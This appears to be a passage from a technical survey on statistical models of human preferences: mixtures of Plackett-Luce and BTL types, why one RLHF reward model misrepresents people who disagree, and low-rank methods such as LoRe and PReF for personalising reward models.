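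Complete rankings make it possible to identify more types. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), Zhao, Piech and Xia proved that r types are not always identifiable when the number of items, n, is at most 2r − 1. Two types are always identifiable with four or more items. They also showed that almost all mixtures of r types are identifiable if r is at most ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋!. With ten items, some mixtures of six types are indistinguishable, but almost all mixtures of up to 24 types are identifiable. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), Zhao and Xia extended the negative result to partial rankings, showing that the shorter the rankings are, the fewer types they can always identify.

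These results concern what could be learned from unlimited data. Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, bounded the error for finite data. Their method turns each complete ranking into a list of pairwise results, groups similar lists into clusters, and estimates scores for each cluster. It then refines the estimates with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between computing how likely each person is to belong to each type and refitting every type's scores with these probabilities as weights.

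Nguyen and Zhang's bound requires a number of people that grows only slightly faster than n when the number of types is fixed. They drop the conditions on the moment matrix, but assume that the types are equally common and that, on enough of the items, the types' log-scores are random draws from a normal distribution. The bound covers the initial clusters, but no theorem guarantees that EM then finds the best solution.

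On rankings of 100 films, their method predicted held-out rankings better than two older methods and ran more than twice as fast as either. These rankings were partly artificial, because Nguyen and Zhang had used another algorithm to fill in missing ratings. On several small datasets of real rankings, an older, much slower EM method was about as accurate.

### One reward model for people who disagree

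In RLHF, developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's answers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single BTL model cannot in general represent a mixture of BTL types. Suppose half the people give A, B and C the scores 4, 2 and 1, and the other half are indifferent. A then beats B in 7 out of 12 comparisons, and B beats C equally often. A BTL model that fits these two results predicts that A beats C 66.2 percent of the time, but the true figure is 65 percent.

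The best-fitting model still produces a ranking. Shirali and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, DPO ranks answers by Borda count, which here means an answer's share of wins against alternatives drawn at random from the dataset. The same reasoning applies to reward models. This ranking matches the order of the true rewards when there is a single type, but it can depend on which alternatives the dataset contains when there are several. In one of their examples, one type gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them 3, 9 and 4. With these preferences unchanged, raising the third answer's share of the alternatives from 2 to 4 percent moves the first answer ahead of the second.

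To see how common this is, they estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. A different mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136 of them.

Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. Suppose one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries can then win the most comparisons even though long and short ones have higher average rewards. This happens because a strong preference can raise the probability of a choice only to 1, so it counts for little more than a moderate one. *The Sign Estimator*, a 2026 conference paper, also finds that the standard approach gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

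Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model should maximise the average reward across types of people. They prove that no method can learn even the order of these averages from anonymous answers. If the dataset links two answers from the same person, a method can estimate how much the types differ and partly correct for the differences.

If every type labels every pair, there is an exact solution. Among the pairs on which all types agree, the log-odds that they choose y₂ over y₁ equal the sum of the types' reward differences, which gives the average. But this method ignores every pair on which any types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent method that trains the policy directly on such data must ignore those pairs.

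They tested this on Llama-3-8B with prompts and answers from HH-RLHF and three simulated types that preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average reward on 93.9 percent of test pairs, up from 89.6 percent with ordinary training. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. The simulation redrew the three types' choices for each pair until they agreed, whereas a real dataset would lose pairs to disagreement.

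### Binary answers and three-way choices

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that one binary answer per person is not enough for a developer to find the groups without knowing who belongs to them. Its counterexample has two equally common groups with opposite preferences. For example, one group gives A, B and C the scores 4, 2 and 1, and the other gives them 1, 2 and 4. Every pair then splits 50:50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

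Three-way choices can distinguish these two groups from indifferent people. The first group chooses A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the second with 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. B therefore gets 29 percent of all choices, while indifferent people would choose it 33 percent of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires an unlimited number of people and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, with weights specific to each person. The features must also vary freely and not depend on who sees the answers.

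Under the conditions of the three-way theorem, two binary answers per person are enough to identify the distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues describe binary comparisons as fundamentally insufficient, but their proof covers only one answer per person. If people in the two opposite groups compare A and C twice, they give the same answer both times 68 percent of the time, while indifferent people do so 50 percent of the time. The average answers determine the odd moments of the weights, and the products of two answers determine the even ones. When Chidambaram and colleagues consider many binary answers per person, they aim to recover each individual's weights, which takes at least as many different pairs as there are features. Pooling answers across people, as Oh and Shah do, requires far fewer from each person.

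Their algorithm, EM-DPO, uses EM to train one language model for each group. They tested it on simulated people with three personalities who chose the phrases that suited them best. The first two personalities were exact opposites, and each person gave one answer. The table shows how often the best of the resulting models predicted each personality's choices, in percent:

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
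|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, binary answers | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Personalities known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results were still far below those with known personalities. Part of the gain may come from a three-way choice giving more information, since it shows that one phrase beat two others.

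In a second test, 1,500 simulated people from four countries gave 32 binary answers each. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single model for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The differences were at most three percentage points.

### What a split vote can mean

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models a narrower kind of disagreement, in which everyone agrees on which answer is better but some preferences are stronger than others. DPO multiplies the difference in reward by a fixed number before converting it into a probability. MixDPO draws this number from a log-normal or gamma distribution, which it learns during training. The number is always positive, so the model cannot represent groups with opposite preferences.

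Imai and colleagues compared the trained models with their starting points on 425 test prompts, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. With Pythia-2.8B and PRISM, a dataset designed to capture differences in values, the win rate was 51.1 percent for DPO, 59.6 percent for the log-normal version and 62.3 percent for the gamma version. On HH-RLHF, the rates were 69.3, 71.7 and 58.2 percent, so the gamma version did much worse than DPO.

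They also interpret the spread of the learned distribution as a measure of how much preferences vary in a dataset. This is doubtful, because MixDPO does not use information about who gave which answer. The spread it learns depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and on how well the reward fits the data.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what one can learn from binary answers without assuming a particular choice model. One anonymous binary answer per person cannot distinguish between at least three explanations for a 50:50 split on a question. Everyone may be choosing at random, the population may consist of two firm camps, or people may see no meaningful difference and choose only because they have to. A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise the model in the second, and ask a better question in the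 third.

Two changes to data collection can distinguish two firm camps from random choice. The first is to ask some people the same question twice. If people are split into two equal, firm camps, two different people disagree half the time, but one person never gives two different answers. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are one half. The gap between the two rates is exactly half the variance between people's average answers, coded as +1 and −1. The second change is to let people abstain, which shows how many have no preference.

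In simulations with 512 anonymous answers per question, a rule that used only these answers did little better than guessing which of the three responses was right. Adding up to 64 repeated questions and 64 answers with an option to abstain made it possible to identify all three reliably. The simulated people answered the repeated question afresh, but real people may remember their first answer, which would make them look more firmly divided than they are. The method also needs many answers to each question, and datasets like HH-RLHF don't have them.

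## Predicting each person's preferences, with Kiran Thekumparampil and Jiaming Xu

The mixed MNL model assigns every person to one of a few types, but someone may share one group's taste in comedies and another's in thrillers. In *Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data* (2015), Oh, Thekumparampil and Xu gave each person their own scores for the items and showed how to estimate those scores when everyone ranks only some of the items.

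### A table with a row for each person

The model is a table with a row for each of m people and a column for each of n items. The entry θ_ij is person i's log-score for item j. Person i prefers item j to item l with probability σ(θ_ij − θ_il). Each person's rankings follow the PL model with the scores in their row.

If the rows had nothing in common, one person's answers would not help to predict another's. The model therefore assumes that each person has r hidden traits u, that each item has r matching traits v, and that

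θ_ij = u_i1 v_j1 + … + u_ir v_jr.

Suppose films have two traits, humour and suspense. A comedy has values of 2 for humour and 0 for suspense, and a thriller has 0 and 1. A person with weights of 1 for humour and 0.5 for suspense gives the films log-scores of 2 and 0.5, and prefers the comedy with probability σ(1.5), or 82 percent. For a person with weights of 0.2 and 1.4, the probability is 27 percent. The analyst infers the traits from the answers rather than choosing them in advance.

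A table of this form has rank r or less. With 1,000 people and 1,000 items, an unrestricted table has a million entries, while a table of rank 3 has r(m + n) − r² = 5,991 free numbers.

A mixture of r types is a special case of the low-rank model, as Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*. Each person has the value 1 for their own type and 0 for the others, and an item's traits are its log-scores under the r types. The low-rank model also handles two groups with exactly opposite preferences, which Oh and Shah's guarantee excludes. It needs only one trait for this, with a positive value for one group and a negative value for the other. However, it requires enough answers from every person to estimate that person's traits.

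### Fitting the table

The obvious approach is to find the table of rank r that makes the observed rankings most probable. This is hard because the average of two tables of rank r can have a higher rank, so the search is not convex and can get stuck at a poor solution.

Oh and colleagues replace the rank with the nuclear norm. Any table is a sum of simple layers, each with one trait per person and one per item, and each layer has a positive size called its singular value. The rank is the number of layers, and the nuclear norm is the sum of their singular values. The method minimises

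−(average log-likelihood) + λ × nuclear norm,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms are convex, so every local minimum is also a global one.

The penalty is lower when people share patterns. Suppose one person's row is (1, −1, 0, 0). If a second person has the same row, the table has one nonzero singular value, 2, so the penalty is 2. If the second row is (0, 0, 1, −1) instead, the table has two singular values of √2, and the penalty rises to 2.83 although the entries are just as large.

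The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a table of zeros.
2. Move the entries a small step in the direction that increases the likelihood.
3. Compute the singular values, subtract a small amount from each, and set any that would become negative to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the table stops changing.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose each person ranks k randomly drawn items. Let α be the dynamic range, here the largest difference between two log-scores of the same person, and let d = (m + n)/2. Oh and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the root-mean-square error over the whole table is at most

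constant × e^(6α) × √(r(m log d + n(log d)²) / (km)).

The total number of ranked items, km, must therefore grow like r(m + n), up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 people, 1,000 items and r = 3, r(m + n) is 6,000, which is six items per person. The logarithmic factors raise this to about 164 per person, before any constant factor. If the true table is only approximately of rank r, the bound has an extra term for the part that r layers can't represent.

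Oh and colleagues also proved a lower bound for the case where there are at least as many items as people. Once km is above r(m + n) log d, no method can have a worst-case expected error below

constant × αe^(−α) × √(rn / (km)).

The two bounds depend on r, n, m and k in the same way, up to logarithmic factors, so the method is minimax optimal in those parameters to that extent. But the bounds differ hugely in their dependence on α. At α = 5, e^(6α) is about 10¹³, while αe^(−α) is about 0.03.

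The factor e^(6α) comes from two worst-case steps in the proof. An answer reveals little when one item is almost certain to win, and allowing for this in every answer introduces a factor of e^(4α). The bound on the noise contributes another factor of e^(2α). In simulations with 50 people, 50 items and α = 5, the error fell in proportion to √(r log d / k), as the theorem predicts. When Oh and colleagues varied α, the error grew at most linearly, so they attribute the exponential factor to a weakness of the analysis.

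As with Rank Centrality, the constants are too large for the bound to predict the error. Even at α = 1, with 1,000 people, 1,000 items and r = 3, the bound is above 800,000 at the largest k that the theorem allows, whereas setting every log-score to zero would give an error of at most 1.

The theorem also assumes that each person sees a random selection of items and ranks at least 24 of them. Film ratings violate the first assumption because people mostly watch films they expect to like. Reward-model data usually violate the second because labellers often see only two answers at a time.

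The same method applies to bundled purchases, such as a toothbrush with toothpaste. The rows are now the items in one category and the columns are the items in the other, and each entry scores a pair for the whole population. Every customer sees a random selection from both categories and buys one pair, with probability proportional to exp(θ). If the two choices did not affect each other, each entry would be the sum of a row value and a column value, and the table would have rank at most 2. Other tables can represent pairs that go especially well together, like two connecting flights. The number of purchases must grow like r times the total number of items in the two categories, again up to a logarithmic factor. The factor for the dynamic range is e^(3α), and a lower bound again matches the rate.

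### Cars with cars, watches with watches

An online shop can ask customers to compare two cars or two watches, but it can hardly ask them to compare a car with a watch. Negahban, Oh and colleagues therefore let some pairs be more likely to be compared than others, and set the probability to zero for pairs that nobody compares. Each observation is one comparison by a randomly chosen person, so the minimum of 24 items no longer applies.

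They adapted the penalty to these probabilities by multiplying the table by the square root of the comparison graph's Laplacian before taking the nuclear norm. The Laplacian is a matrix that records how often each pair meets. With the same adjustment, the error measures how far off the score differences are, averaged over the pairs that people actually compare. The main term of the bound is

constant × (a factor for the dynamic range) × √(r max(m, n) log(m + n) / N),

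where N is the total number of comparisons. If no log-score is above 5 in absolute value, the factor for the dynamic range is about 22,000, which is still pessimistic but far below 10¹³.

Fitting all the categories together lets answers about cars improve predictions about watches. With G equally large categories, fitting each one separately means estimating everyone's traits G times, each time from 1/G of the data. In theory, this makes the error √G times as large as in a joint fit. In a simulation with 360 people, 360 items and 16,384 comparisons, as the number of categories rose, the error of the joint fit stayed about the same, while the error of the separate fits increased, though more slowly than √G. Even a joint fit doesn't show whether a person prefers a certain car to a certain watch, because each category's scores have their own arbitrary scale, as each prompt's do in a reward model.

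The choice of pairs also matters within a category. In a simulation with 300 people and 300 items, Negahban and colleagues tested random pairing, a chain in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, and two groups of items joined by a single pair. When the two halves of the items had different average scores, the chain and the two groups gave much larger errors in the scores than random pairing did. According to the theory, comparing every item with one central item is nearly as good as random pairing.

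They also tested rank-breaking for people who rank all the items they see. The upper bound for the split rankings has a smaller factor, e^(2α) instead of e^(6α), but in simulations splitting gave larger errors than the full likelihood.

### Tests on jokes, dishes and votes

Negahban and colleagues compared the low-rank method with a single PL scale for everyone and with a table fitted without a penalty. The clearest test of personal preferences used 7,200 people's ratings of the same 100 jokes. The methods learned from a random selection of the jokes and predicted how each person would rank the rest. The low-rank method beat both alternatives for most sizes of the training set, and rank-breaking did about as well. When the training set had very few jokes, the single scale was best.

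A second dataset had 250,320 answers to questions about which of two dishes, among 100 dishes, is more similar to a third. The low-rank method again predicted held-out answers best, especially with little training data. Since both rows and columns represent dishes, this result supports the low-rank assumption for similarity judgments but not for differences between people.

The third dataset was a poll from the 1997 Irish presidential election, in which 807 participants ranked all five candidates. Negahban and colleagues divided them into 60 groups by sex, marital status, social class and location, with an average of 13 people each. The low-rank method and the single scale predicted held-out rankings equally well. The fitted table had rank 4, the maximum for five candidates when each row sums to zero, so the penalty had not removed any layers.

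### Reward models for individual people

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same factorisation to personalise reward models. It takes the factorisation from earlier research on rankings by many users, including work by Lu and Negahban that also inspired Oh and colleagues' analysis.

For a language model, an item is a prompt together with an answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a limit of 2,048 tokens, there are about 10^9226 possible texts. New prompts and answers keep arriving, and a table would have no data on them. A neural network therefore computes an item's traits from its text. Person i's reward for answer y to prompt x is

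a_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + a_ir φ_r(x, y),

where the components φ are the same for everyone and the weights a belong to the person.

The developer first trains the components and weights together, on comparisons that record who made them. For a new user, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only the r weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression, and the amount of data needed depends on r rather than on the number of possible answers.

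The first stage is not convex, because the weights multiply the output of a network, and Oh's guarantees do not cover it. Oh and colleagues had listed finding a good starting point for non-convex methods as an open problem. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) starts from the largest layers of the table of observed answers and then refines them by maximum likelihood. The quality of the models varied much more from run to run with random starting points.

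Their approach, called PReF, needs several people to judge the same pair of answers. This happens automatically in Oh's setting, where each item appears in about k rankings if there are as many people as items. It rarely happens in language-model data. PRISM, for example, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries but no prompts shared between users. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate 50 people's judgments on each prompt.

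### How many comparisons a new user needs

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer first compared 15 pairs of answers, and PReF used these choices to estimate their weights. For 15 more prompts, the volunteers then chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised version. They preferred the personalised version 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 77 percent). The components came from simulated users with preferences about seven attributes, such as length. The study did not compare the personalised answers with answers adapted to the average user, so part of the gain could come from changes that most people like.

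Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on 643 PRISM participants and tested it on another 643, using even fewer comparisons, about four from each new user. They reported that LoRe correctly predicted 71.0 percent of the new users' other choices, compared with 61.0 percent for a single shared reward model.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, did not find this advantage when they tested LoRe on the same datasets. Their own method, VRF, describes each person by a probability distribution instead of a single set of weights, so it can represent how uncertain an estimate is. The table shows the accuracy for new users in percent:

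| Dataset | Shared model (Bose and colleagues) | LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | Shared model (Lee and colleagues) | LoRe (Lee and colleagues) | VRF (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

This is not an exact replication, because Bose and colleagues used fixed text features from an existing reward model, while Lee and colleagues trained a whole model of 0.6 billion parameters. But the shared model's accuracy on PRISM was almost the same in both studies, and only LoRe's ten-point lead disappeared. This makes it doubtful that four comparisons are enough to personalise a reward model for real people.

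The largest gain in Lee and colleagues' tests was on PersonalLLM, whose users are simulated. Each user's scores are a weighted sum of the scores of ten reward models, so the low-rank assumption holds by construction. When the users are most diverse, almost all of them follow just one of the ten models, so the population is close to a mixture of ten types. On the two datasets with real people, VRF's lead over the shared model was at most two percentage points.

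In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar model on simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. With ten comparisons from each new user, the model predicted about 70 percent of their choices. It adapted well with 30 comparisons, and further comparisons helped only slightly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons in their prompts, though both date from 2024 and newer models may do better.

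This experiment also showed why the training data must record who made each comparison. Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained without this information, and refitted its last layer for each new user. This did not make the model more accurate, which suggests that its features did not capture the differences between people.

Barreto and colleagues also analysed how many people should supply the training data. If m people make k comparisons each, the gap between a fixed model's average loss on these data and its average loss in the whole population is, for large m, at most about

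√(2 ln(2/δ) × (V_within/k + V_between) / m)

with probability 1 − δ. V_within is the variance of the loss among one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and V_between is the variance of the average loss between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the first term, so for a fixed total the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a newly drawn person. This does not mean that one comparison per person is enough to train the components, because a single answer says very little about someone's r weights. The bound describes how well the training data represent the population, and in practice a developer needs both many people and several answers from each.

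A new user may not have made any comparisons yet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes a reward model that uses a low-rank matrix of coefficients to account for information about the annotator. Such a model could make a first prediction from what is already known about the user.

### Choosing what people compare

A developer can also reduce the number of comparisons by choosing them well. If two answers differ only in length, a person's choice reveals their weight for length but nothing about their weight for formality. A comparison whose outcome is almost certain also reveals little. The information from one comparison is

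p(1 − p) × zzᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins and z is the list of differences between the two answers' components. Adding these matrices over all the comparisons shows which combinations of weights are still uncertain.

After the user answers each question, PReF finds the combination of weights it has the least information about and generates two responses that differ along that combination. In tests on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

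Thekumparampil later worked on choosing questions for a group of people who share one PL model. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) studies how to rank a large collection of answers when people rank only a few at a time. The method chooses which sets to show by D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the total information matrix. This minimises the volume of the region of plausible parameter values. If every question concerned only length, the determinant would be zero, however many people answered.

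The difficulty is the number of possible sets, since 100 answers can form 3,921,225 sets of four. The standard Frank-Wolfe algorithm starts with some mix of sets, then repeatedly searches every possible set for the one that would improve the design most and shifts some weight to it. Thekumparampil and colleagues search only a random sample of the sets in each round, which makes the method practical for large collections. They analysed the algorithm mathematically and tested it on synthetic data and public language datasets.
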